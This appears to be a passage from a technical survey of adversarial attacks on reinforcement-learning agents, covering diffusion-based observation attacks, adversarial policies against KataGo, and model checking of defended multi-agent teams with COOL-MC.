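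DMBP and DP-DQN both work very well against small pixel noise. Sun and colleagues tested a Pong agent under projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step several times, with a budget of one gray level (ε = 1/255). The agent scored −21.0 without DMBP and 20.8 with it. On Freeway, DP-DQN scored 29.0 at ε = 15/255, about what Sun and Zheng's agent scored with no attack.

DMBP also coped with attacks that alter the whole image, which Korkmaz had proposed in 2023. Rotating the Pong screen by one degree reduced the score of the regularized agent SA-DQN to −18, while an agent with DMBP scored 14.6. For larger rotations and shifts, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model on randomly rotated or shifted images, and the agent scored about 19 to 20. Fine-tuning therefore works well against a known attack, but these results give little evidence of how the defense would handle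 an unfamiliar one.

### False images that look real

SHIFT, a diffusion attack that Sun and colleagues published in November 2025, replaces the true image with a realistic image of a different situation. For example, the ball in Pong may be somewhere else, or a pedestrian may be missing from a crosswalk. Such an image already looks like a valid observation, so a denoiser has little to remove.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each false image to fit what has really happened so far. SHIFT-I continues the false history the agent has already seen, as in the earlier example of the car that seems to have crossed.

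The tests covered four Atari games, the shooter Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. Each result is an average over 10 runs. The attacker knows the policy and any defense, and sees the true state at every step. Three of the five defenses, SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, change only the training. WocaR-DQN adds an estimate of the worst-case return to the training objective. The table gives the scores under a SHIFT attack at every step. Without an attack, an ordinary agent scores 21.0 on Pong and 34.1 on Freeway.

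| Defense | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

On Pong, only DMBP under SHIFT-O won more than an occasional point. On Freeway, DP-DQN's score fell from 29.0 under PGD to 10.6 under SHIFT-I, no better than with no defense. In AirSim under SHIFT-O, the three training-based defenses scored lower than the undefended agent, with CAR-DQN at 0.9 compared with 9.8 for no defense.

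Sun and colleagues write that SHIFT breaks all known defenses. This claim is fair for Pong but too strong for Freeway, where SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and DMBP all kept more than half of the unattacked score under both versions of the attack. They also left out several defenses, including ATLA, because training them on images would take too much compute. Ten runs can also be too few for a precise average. In Doom, DMBP averaged −185 under SHIFT-O with a standard deviation of 232.

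How often the attacker intervenes also matters. When SHIFT-O falsified at most a quarter of the observations, DMBP still scored 31.0 on Freeway. SHIFT-I did at least as much damage to DP-DQN on Freeway at the quarter rate as at the full rate. This comparison is slightly misleading because SHIFT-I keeps generating false images between the attacked steps, to keep the false observations consistent with one another, so the agent doesn't get true observations during those steps either.

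SHIFT isn't limited to B_ε(s), so the score of 10.6 is not an upper bound on DP-DQN's worst case at 15/255. It does show that the budget excludes an attack that matters. SHIFT also requires more of the attacker, who has to replace the agent's whole image and needs about 0.2 seconds to generate each one on the study's workstation. This rate of about five images a second is fast enough for some systems but too slow for many cameras.

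SHIFT isn't necessarily the best attack of its kind, either. It steers each image toward an action with a low Q-value, but it doesn't train an attacker over whole episodes as PA-AD does. An attack that plans its false images across an episode might lower the scores further.

### Why a detector may have nothing to find

A detector might still flag an attack that a denoiser can't undo. On Freeway, Sun and colleagues tried two detectors that monitor how much the image changes from one frame to the next. Both caught PGD at 15/255 but missed PGD at 1/255 and the two versions of SHIFT. A third detector, which looks for traces of diffusion models, caught over 95 percent of ordinary generated images but less than 5 percent of SHIFT's. They had not trained it on SHIFT images, so a better detector for this attack may well be possible.

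There is also a limit that no amount of training can remove. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues proposed illusory attacks in 2024, in which the false trajectory has to follow the same probability distribution as a normal one. Suppose h is everything the agent has observed and done, and D(h) is the probability that a detector raises an alarm after h. Then

alarm rate under attack − false alarm rate = Σₕ [P_attack(h) − P_normal(h)] · D(h)

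The difference between a detector's alarm rates with and without an attack can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of its inputs in the two cases. If these distributions are identical, every detector raises the alarm equally often in both cases, so it is no better than guessing.

Suppose the robot vacuum ends half its evenings, at random, with 23 percent charge and the other half with 18 percent. An attacker with a budget of 5 points swaps the two readings. The robot still reads 23 on half its evenings and 18 on the rest, but it now takes the stairs when it has charge to spare and the long route when its charge is low. Later readings must also match the robot's behavior, because a robot that stops in the kitchen while its meter shows plenty of charge is an obvious anomaly.

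The requirement also restricts the attacker. Showing 18 every evening would send the robot along the stairs more often, but it would change the distribution, which a detector could notice. The limit applies only to information the attacker controls, so a second charge sensor that the attacker can't reach would expose the swap on the first evening. Sun and colleagues likewise note that a single true observation can expose SHIFT-I if it arrives in time. They also write that exact illusory attacks don't scale to images, so SHIFT-I only approximates one.

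### Training an attacker against the finished defense

The best general test is to freeze the agent and its reactive defense, then train an attacker against them. Venkatesh and colleagues ran this test in 2026 on the defense that tracks a set of possible true states and acts on the worst of them. Their results also show that such a test can easily go wrong.

On a continuous grid world, the undefended agent seemed robust to a ten-step gradient attack, earning 4.06 compared with 4.08 without an attack. Another attack with the same ε reduced this to −20.75 by trying 32 false observations at each step and picking the one that led to the action with the lowest Q-value.

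Twenty-one attackers were trained on a 5 × 5 grid and tested on 500 separately trained copies of the defended agent. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 at the goal and loses 10 at a bomb, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Attackers that saw only the true position reduced the defended agent's average score to −159. Those that also saw the agent's set of possible states reduced it to −435. The theory predicts this effect of memory, and a test that ignored the memory would have made the defense look much better.

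Even the stronger attackers were far from the best possible. With no attack, the defended agent averaged −687, because in about 70 percent of episodes it was so cautious that it wandered until time ran out. Every attacker could have matched this result by reporting the true position at every step, yet the trained attackers left the agent with a higher return. This may be partly because Venkatesh and colleagues trained them on three copies of the agent and reused them on the other 500. To deal with this problem, they sensibly included the unattacked return when they took the minimum for each copy.

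An attacker can also fail to learn anything. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, an attacker rewarded only for ending the episode early never did so in training against four of the five defended agents. Venkatesh and colleagues call such tests vacuous and don't count them as evidence of robustness. They then trained attackers with an extra reward for tilting the pole and moving the cart off center. Under the new attacker, one defended agent's score fell from a perfect 500 to 100, while its undefended counterpart scored 335.

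### Attacks on safety limits

Return can be the wrong thing to measure in safe reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low, such as the number of steps over a speed limit. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked such controllers in five simulated tasks and on a small robot car.

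The attacker builds its own substitute models from 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying and a simulator of the same task, without querying the victim or seeing its network. The attack did about as much damage when the recordings came from another controller for the same task instead of the victim.

On a simulated driving map, the attack raised the average safety cost from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. On a drone task, larger attack budgets raised both the cost and the return. A test that recorded only the return would have missed these failures. Total cost can also be misleading. On another drone task, larger budgets made the drone violate its limit more often per step but also ended most episodes early, so the total cost per episode stopped rising.

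Fan and colleagues also attacked controllers with six defenses. In a car task at ε = 0.10, the undefended controller's average cost was 96.8. Three controllers trained on attacked or noisy observations resisted random noise well, but their costs under the new attack were still between 65 and 72. On one drone task, these three did worse than the undefended controller.

Regularization did better, and one version cut the car's average cost to 0.8. But an attacker with access to the controller's gradients raised it to 7.5, so some of the apparent protection depended on the attacker lacking that access. The same version had an average cost of 0.0 on the drone task, but earned only about half the undefended controller's return without an attack. Each average covers 50 episodes of a single trained controller. Even if none of the 50 episodes had a violation, the true violation rate under the same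 attack could still be nearly 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The attack drove the physical car off the track in 17 of 19 runs. The car never left the track in 5 runs with random noise of the same size or in 20 runs without an attack. The attacker altered the numbers that encode the camera image inside the car's software, so the result applies when the car's computer is compromised. It doesn't show that someone could do the same by holding a picture in front of the camera.

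### Tests that no agent could pass

A successful attack proves that an agent fails under a particular threat model, but not that a better defense exists. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge where the attacker can hide all useful information from the agent. A robust agent should take another route if there is one, but if the bridge is the only way to the goal, crossing it becomes virtually impossible for any policy, regardless of training time.

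Some of SHIFT's results may be of this kind. If the attacker removes a pedestrian from the only camera's image and the rest of the scene stays plausible, no policy can detect when it needs to brake. Its only option would be to drive slowly at every crosswalk, which would greatly reduce its performance when nobody is attacking. More training on images won't solve this, but a second sensor might.

To help determine whether an agent did badly because its defense was inadequate or because the attack made the task unsolvable, a tester can freeze the attack and train a new agent against it. If the new agent does well, the task was still solvable and the old defense was inadequate. If it does badly, the task may be unsolvable under that attack, or the training may have failed.

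## Experiments with adversarial opponents

Researchers look for adversarial policies by freezing the victim's policy, training an opponent against it, and counting how often the opponent wins. As in experiments with false observations, the result is only an upper bound on the victim's worst-case performance. In contests between simulated robots and in the board game Go, victims that had learned to beat one adversary lost many games to the next.

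### Simulated robot contests

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that another team had trained for two-player contests. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick against a goalkeeper. In Sumo, each robot tries to stay standing until the other falls. The victims had learned through self-play, practicing against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps.

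The attacker again faces an ordinary MDP, but the transition probabilities depend on the victim's network and are unknown to the attacker, so it has to learn by playing. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the victim's training, and rewarded it only for winning. The adversary had no access to the victim's network. Training took about 8 hours on four processor cores.

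In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact. Blockers that stayed limp or moved at random won less than 1 percent of games, so strange behavior alone wasn't enough to make the runner fall.

The attack was less effective in Sumo, where an adversary that falls over loses immediately. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when both robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the victim observing fewer numbers that the adversary controls, 15 instead of 24. That is plausible, but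 a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and the experiment changed both at once.

To find out why the attack works, they hid the adversary's movements from the runner by replacing the adversary's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner won 99 percent of its games against the same adversary, so the adversary had been winning almost entirely because of what the runner saw. But masking is a poor defense in general, because it raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 percent.

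A more natural defense is to train the runner further against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. A runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against a normal blocker. A runner trained against both lost to the normal blocker in 57 percent of games instead of 48.

Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The retraining may still have helped, since the attacker now had to make physical contact. But the defense would have looked successful if the retrained runner had been tested only against the old adversary.

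### The cyclic attack on KataGo

These robots were not very good at their games, so a stronger agent might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the tree.

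The adversary is a smaller program of the same type. It plays only against the frozen victim and learns only from its own moves. When its search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it queries the victim's network for a likely reply. The attacker therefore needs to run the network but doesn't need to see its weights. Training begins against early versions of KataGo and moves to later ones that search more.

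When KataGo played without search, the first adversary beat it in 99.9 percent of games by inducing it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. A second adversary, trained against the patched program, used a completely different strategy that also works against the unpatched one.

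This second strategy is the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary starts with a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save its stones, for example by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply one move before the adversary captures the ring.

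| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. With only 50 games at that level, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent.

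Search is the closest thing in Go to a reactive defense, because it checks the network's suggestions before every move. More search helps, but the improvement is far too slow. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo, with a million visits, had missed its last chance to win. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it comfortably, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the adversary. An agent's average strength can therefore be a poor predictor of its worst-case performance.

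Even these win rates may understate the problem. The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in 5 of those it had reached a winning position and then blundered. The adversary had modeled KataGo as playing without search. When Wang and colleagues had it simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the right move in all five positions, though one of them required 100,000 simulated visits for each of KataGo's replies. They suggest training a model to imitate the victim using less computation.

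### How much the attacker has to know

The attack also works, though less reliably, when the attacker can't run the victim's network. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a beginner would expect to win no games. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90 percent of games without computer help.

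At the other extreme is an attacker who has the victim's weights. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) points out that this attacker can win half the games without any training by running a copy of the victim. A win rate near 50 percent therefore reveals a weakness only if the opponent took little computation to train or plays badly in other respects. The paper accordingly defines a policy's training-compute robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games, using no more computation per move than the victim. An attack gives an upper bound on this minimum if it succeeds and no bound if it fails.

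### Training on attack positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack by starting 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo without any search won 94.1 percent of 2,000 games against the original adversary, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. With 32 visits, it won all 50 test games.

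Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks. It won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, which had trained on such positions for more than twice as long. Against the December 2023 network, a retrained cyclic adversary won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. To look for other weaknesses, they trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that didn't yet use the cyclic attack. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which this network becomes superhuman.

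The adversary uses a strategy called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but Go forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the adversary's apparently dead groups then survives, with disastrous results for KataGo. The mistake is strange because KataGo's developers trained it under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The gift attack becomes much less effective when KataGo searches more.

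In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network. It won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. Training started from the May 2023 adversary and took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 GPU. The win rate was still rising when they stopped.

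### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers had trained it on a small number of attack positions and added new ones only occasionally. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough method called iterated adversarial training. They started with the KataGo network as the victim and the adversary from the original cyclic attack, and ran nine rounds. In each round they trained the victim against the latest adversary until its win rate leveled off, then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it. The victim played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill.

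The final victim loses only a few percent of games to the original attack and to all the later ones it trained on. It stayed resistant to the earlier attacks, perhaps because its training data still included games from every previous round. However, it became somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of games to the undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

The ninth adversary, which the final victim had never trained against, won 59 percent of games when the victim used 4,096 visits per move and 42 percent when it used 65,536, so the victim's worst-case win rate at 65,536 visits is at most 58 percent. The adversary used 600 visits per move and a network about one-fiftieth the size of the victim's. It still captures rings, but with a small, diamond-shaped group inside. A human who can beat one cyclic attack can beat them all, but the victim had to learn each variation separately.

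The earlier rounds also show that a failed attack is easily mistaken for evidence of a good defense. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the victims they were trained to beat, but the ninth beats all the earlier victims, even at 4,096 visits. Someone who stopped after round eight might therefore have wrongly concluded that the victim was robust. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck refining the first strategy that partly worked.

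A real attacker wouldn't have the intermediate victims to practice on, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final victim alone. These won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits, again with cyclic attacks, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096 visits. That is an improvement over the undefended KataGo, which lost 97 percent of games to the original adversary at 4,096 visits. However, the ninth adversary won 59 percent at the same level, so a better attack could still exploit the weakness.

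### Changing the network

KataGo's developer suggested that the vulnerability might come from the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points layer by layer. It may have learned to use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, which would fail on a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board to each other directly.

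Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer from scratch, entirely through self-play. They estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. It also beat a convolutional network they had trained as a control, so it was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers.

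This rules out convolution as the sole cause and makes self-play the main suspected cause. A program that plays only against itself rarely encounters a large ring under attack, so it gets little practice in handling one. The experiment does not show whether a transformer would do better if it were much deeper or also trained on attack positions.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more favorable result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 openings that already contained a ring and let the original adversary play on. It won 70.4 percent of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.9 percent against the hybrid. Both networks had learned from human games, so the difference probably comes from the design. But they tested only against the old adversary,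 and the vision transformer that later lost 78 percent of its games would also have looked robust in that kind of test.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often. This is evidence of better average play, but someone would have to train a new adversary against the networks to learn whether the cyclic weakness is gone.

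### What attack and defense cost

The table lists the main results from Tseng and colleagues. The last column compares the total computation used to produce the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the total used to produce the victim. A dash means they give no exact figure.

| Victim | New adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's compute / victim's |
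|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Trained from an early checkpoint | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The vision transformer is an exception because its own training was so short, at 563 GPU-days. Retraining the adversary took 409 GPU-days, on top of the 2,223 already used to train it for the original attack.

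By this measure, attacking a fully trained Go program usually takes much less computation than building one. The comparison is skewed in the attacker's favor, though, because most of the victim's computation went into learning to play Go. In the nine rounds alone, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the victims. The fourth adversary, for example, took 1,195 GPU-days to train, and the next victim learned to beat it in 12.

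Tseng and colleagues find this hopeful. If defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, a program that trains on enough attacks might eventually withstand them all. But the defender also has to find those attacks, which takes up almost all the compute in each round of iterated training. A real attacker has to find only one that the defender hasn't trained on. More efficient ways of generating attacks would therefore help the defender most, provided that attackers didn't use them too.

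### From each attack to every attack

There is also a logical gap between the two claims:

- For every attack ν, there is a policy π that withstands ν.
- There is a policy π that withstands every attack ν.

The experiments support the first claim but not the second, which is robustness. Rock-paper-scissors shows that the first can hold without the second. A player can easily beat an opponent who always plays rock by switching to paper, and can counter constant paper or scissors just as easily. But the player will never find a fixed choice that beats all three by switching from one to another, because none exists.

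Go is easier to defend in principle because it is a finite game with no hidden information or chance, so perfect play exists and needs no randomness. The difficulty is finding perfect play, or play close enough to it that no practical attack succeeds. Nine rounds are too few to show whether iterated training is approaching that level. The final victim does resist all eight earlier adversaries at once, rather than losing old defenses as it gains new ones. But the compute needed to find each new attack did not rise steadily, and Tseng and colleagues stopped the rounds at different points, so the amounts are hard to compare anyway.

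Tseng and colleagues define a weaker standard than perfect play. They call a program human-robust if no ordinary skilled player could take over at any point and reliably get a much better result. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur could stop any of the attacks in a move or two. Their failures are therefore more serious than just falling short of perfect play.

They also suggest replacing plain self-play with methods that train against a varied population of opponents or aim directly at an equilibrium of the game. Their other suggestion is to let the victim keep learning while attackers learn to beat it. This would take away the attacker's greatest advantage, unlimited practice against a fixed target. It would also make the defense harder to evaluate, since test results might no longer apply once the victim has learned more.

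A small experiment from October 2026, reported in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, suggests how such a contest might go. Over eight generations, AI coding agents took turns rewriting attack and defense programs for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. On the humanoid, the attackers shifted toward targeting the new defense itself in the fifth and sixth generations. The defenders adapted to some attacks, but others continued to break the defense. The comparison with KataGo is loose because each robot had only one run and the agents revised programs instead of training policies.

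## Model checking a defended agent against one given attack

In a 2023 study, Gross and colleagues used model checking to compute how often teams of cooperating agents fail under a fixed attack, with and without denoisers.

### From several agents to one Markov chain

The agents in a team act at the same moment and share one reward. Each has its own neural network and may observe only part of the state. A model checker expects a single decision-maker, so Gross and colleagues treat the team as one agent whose action is a list of the members' actions. For two agents in state s, this joint action is

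a = ( π₁(d₁(ν₁(o₁))), π₂(d₂(ν₂(o₂))) )

where oᵢ is agent i's true observation in s, νᵢ is the attack on that agent, dᵢ is its denoiser and πᵢ is its policy. Leaving out the attacks, the denoisers or both gives the cases needed for comparison.

None of these functions has memory or randomness, so the state alone determines the joint action. The only remaining randomness comes from the environment, such as a machine breaking down. COOL-MC can then build the induced Markov chain state by state, as it does for a single agent, and pass it to Storm. It stops exploring at states where later events can no longer affect the property, so the size of the chain depends on the property. For one team of agents, it ranged from 9,241 to 11,871 states.

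COOL-MC queries the neural networks without analyzing their weights, so it can handle networks of any size or design. It treats the attack and the denoiser the same way.

### Three small worlds

The largest of the three benchmarks is a factory with four machines and two jobs of four operations each. One agent controls each machine and decides at every step whether to work on job 1, work on job 2 or wait. Energy prices vary, and an operation is delayed in 10 percent of cases. A run fails if two machines work on the same job at once, a machine performs an operation out of order, or the budget or time runs out. Without an attack, the trained agents finish both jobs in only 58 percent of runs. Gross and colleagues wanted to show that they could check such agents, and didn't try to train the best possible ones.

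In the second benchmark, three trains must reach their stations without colliding, and a train has a 5 percent chance of stopping when it should move. The agents succeed with probability 0.99. The full model has only 217 states, so Storm could compute the highest success probability of any policy, which is also 0.99.

The third is the dining philosophers problem. Three agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. The run fails if two agents grab the same fork or one of them starves. The trained agents never fail, however long the run lasts. Their chain has seven states with one transition each, so they eventually repeat a fixed pattern. A tester running simulations could not have established that the agents never fail without also noticing this repetition.

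### What the attack and the denoiser changed

Gross and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1 to attack each agent separately in every state the team visited. The table gives the probability of each kind of failure.

| Failure | No attack, no denoiser | Attack only | Denoiser only | Attack and denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: jobs not finished | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
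| Factory: two machines on one job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Factory: wrong order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Factory: bankruptcy | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Trains: not all arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dining: starvation or fork collision | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attack made bankruptcy 25 times as likely but raised the chance of not finishing the jobs by only two percentage points. A tester who recorded only finished jobs would have seen almost no effect. The kinds of failure overlap, so their probabilities don't add up to the total.

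Simulation could also have missed the starting risk of bankruptcy. If the true probability is 0.004, there is a 67 percent chance that 100 simulated runs will include no bankruptcies.

In the factory and railway environments, the denoiser restored every probability to its original value, at the precision reported. In the dining problem, it raised the probability of failure from 0 to 1 even without an attack. Evaluators who tested the defended agents only under attack would have found the same certain failure, but might have attributed it to the attack.

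### How strong is the evidence for the denoiser?

Each probability in the table is exact for the attack used but only a lower bound on the worst case. With the denoiser, the worst-case probability of bankruptcy is at least 0.004 and could be far higher.

A better attack would probably do more damage. Gross and colleagues computed the attack's gradient from the policy alone, but the denoiser changed the altered observation before the policy received it, so the gradient no longer showed which change would do the most harm. An adaptive attack would compute the gradient through the denoiser and the policy together, which is possible because both are neural networks. The study's threat model assumes that the defender knows the attack method and that the attacker knows the policies and the environment but not the denoiser, whereas the usual advice is to assume that the attacker knows the defense.

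The attack is also not designed to cause a particular failure or to favor harmful actions. The probability of performing operations in the wrong order stayed at 0.25 under attack, but an attacker trying to cause that failure might well have succeeded. Such an attacker could also plan several steps ahead and coordinate the false observations given to different agents.

The test was also easy for the denoisers because Gross and colleagues trained them on the same attack at the same ε. They collected states while training the policies, attacked each one, and trained the denoiser to recover the original. They used 1,000 states for the factory, 11 for the trains and 7 for the dining problem. The chains for the trains have 8 to 13 states, depending on the property, and the dining chain has 7. The training data for these two benchmarks could therefore have included nearly every state the denoiser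 later had to restore, so success on the trains is weak evidence that it can restore unfamiliar states.

The factory result is better evidence because the chain has over ten times as many states as the denoiser's training set. But the factory observations consist of whole numbers, so rounding each number would also undo any change of 0.1.

It is less clear why the dining denoiser failed after training on so few states. One possible cause is that Gross and colleagues added artificial data by randomly shuffling the numbers within observations, which gave the dining problem 9,993 shuffled examples and only 14 ordinary ones. Training may also have gone wrong, since the denoisers' final losses ranged from 0.0005 to 2 million, but Gross and colleagues don't report which loss belongs to which benchmark. Whatever the cause, a few wrong actions can break a pattern that has to work forever.

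These weaknesses come from the attack and the denoisers, not from the model checking. Gross and colleagues note that a user can replace the fast gradient sign method with any other attack. COOL-MC could check an adaptive attack or a trained attacker in the same way if the attack depends only on the current state.

### Where the savings come from

In the factory, fixing the policies cuts the model from about 10 million states to 11,629 and from about 2 billion transitions to 27,157. Storm ran out of memory after 22 minutes on the full model. Building and checking the resulting chain took 2 hours and 20 minutes on a laptop-class computer.

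The saving is sometimes smaller. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the tool and tested it on single agents without attacks. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | States in full model | States in chain | Time to build chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds |
| Crazy Climber (Atari) | 57,344 | 8,193 | 3 minutes |
| Avoiding obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 minutes |
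| Avoiding obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 minutes |

In the obstacle task, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles. On a 10 × 10 grid, there are 100³ = 1,000,000 ways to place the agent and the obstacles. The chain has the same number of states, which suggests that fixing the policy ruled out none of these arrangements. Fixing the policy did remove three-quarters of the transitions, which was enough for Storm to check the chain, although it had run out of memory on the full model. On the 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC built the chain but Storm failed to check it.

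The method therefore saves the most when the policy keeps the system within a small part of its possible states. It may save less in a highly random environment, which can take the agent to almost any state, or when an attack or a faulty denoiser pushes the agent into states it would normally avoid.

More agents also make the problem harder. When Gross and colleagues tested larger versions of the dining problem, checking the full model ran out of memory at 11 agents, while their method handled up to 18. At 19, the model was too large for the software to read. Each agent has two possible actions, so n agents have 2ⁿ joint actions, and the tool must make a function call for each one in every state, or 262,144 calls per state with 18 agents. The experiments with attacks and denoisers involved at most four agents.

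Another approach is to check the agents one at a time. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own rule for acceptable behavior and counts the team as safe if every agent obeys its rule. The checks can run in parallel, and they apply to networks with memory, which COOL-MC doesn't support directly. But some failures come from a combination of actions. In the factory, either of two machines may safely start work on job 1, but not both at once. Separate checks can rule this out only if the individual rules are strict enough to prevent the conflict. Marzari and colleagues describe the question of when separate checks guarantee the team's safety as open.

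### Failures that an average hides

The factory has a high failure rate even without an attack, so a defense is only part of what makes a team safe. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) argue that tests of cooperating agents have concentrated on attacks and neglected the failures that agents cause by themselves. Their method compares the agents' Q-values at the start of a run. For example, a starting state is worth testing if one agent expects a total reward of 100 and its partner expects 20, although both will receive the same reward. The method found more failures than ordinary random or genetic search in most of their experiments, but it only chooses tests and can't prove that a team is safe.

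A single reward can also combine failures that a user needs to measure separately. In a later paper also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked an agent that orders blood platelets, which expire after about five days. The training penalty combines shortages and waste, with shortages counting five times as much. A blood bank couldn't tell from the average penalty alone how often it would run out. Model checking gave a 2.9 percent probability of running out within 200 steps and a 1.1 percent probability of filling the storage, which can lead to waste.

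A policy that performs optimally in a model can still have a weakness. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained an agent on a model of sepsis treatment built from about 17,000 patient records. Its patients survive with probability 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in the model. To see which information the agent relied on, Gross removed one input at a time and checked the policy again. Survival depended most on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. In a separate test, this was the most important input in 93.4 percent of states, ahead of every measure of the patient's condition. The agent may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose, which could fail on patients unlike those in the model.

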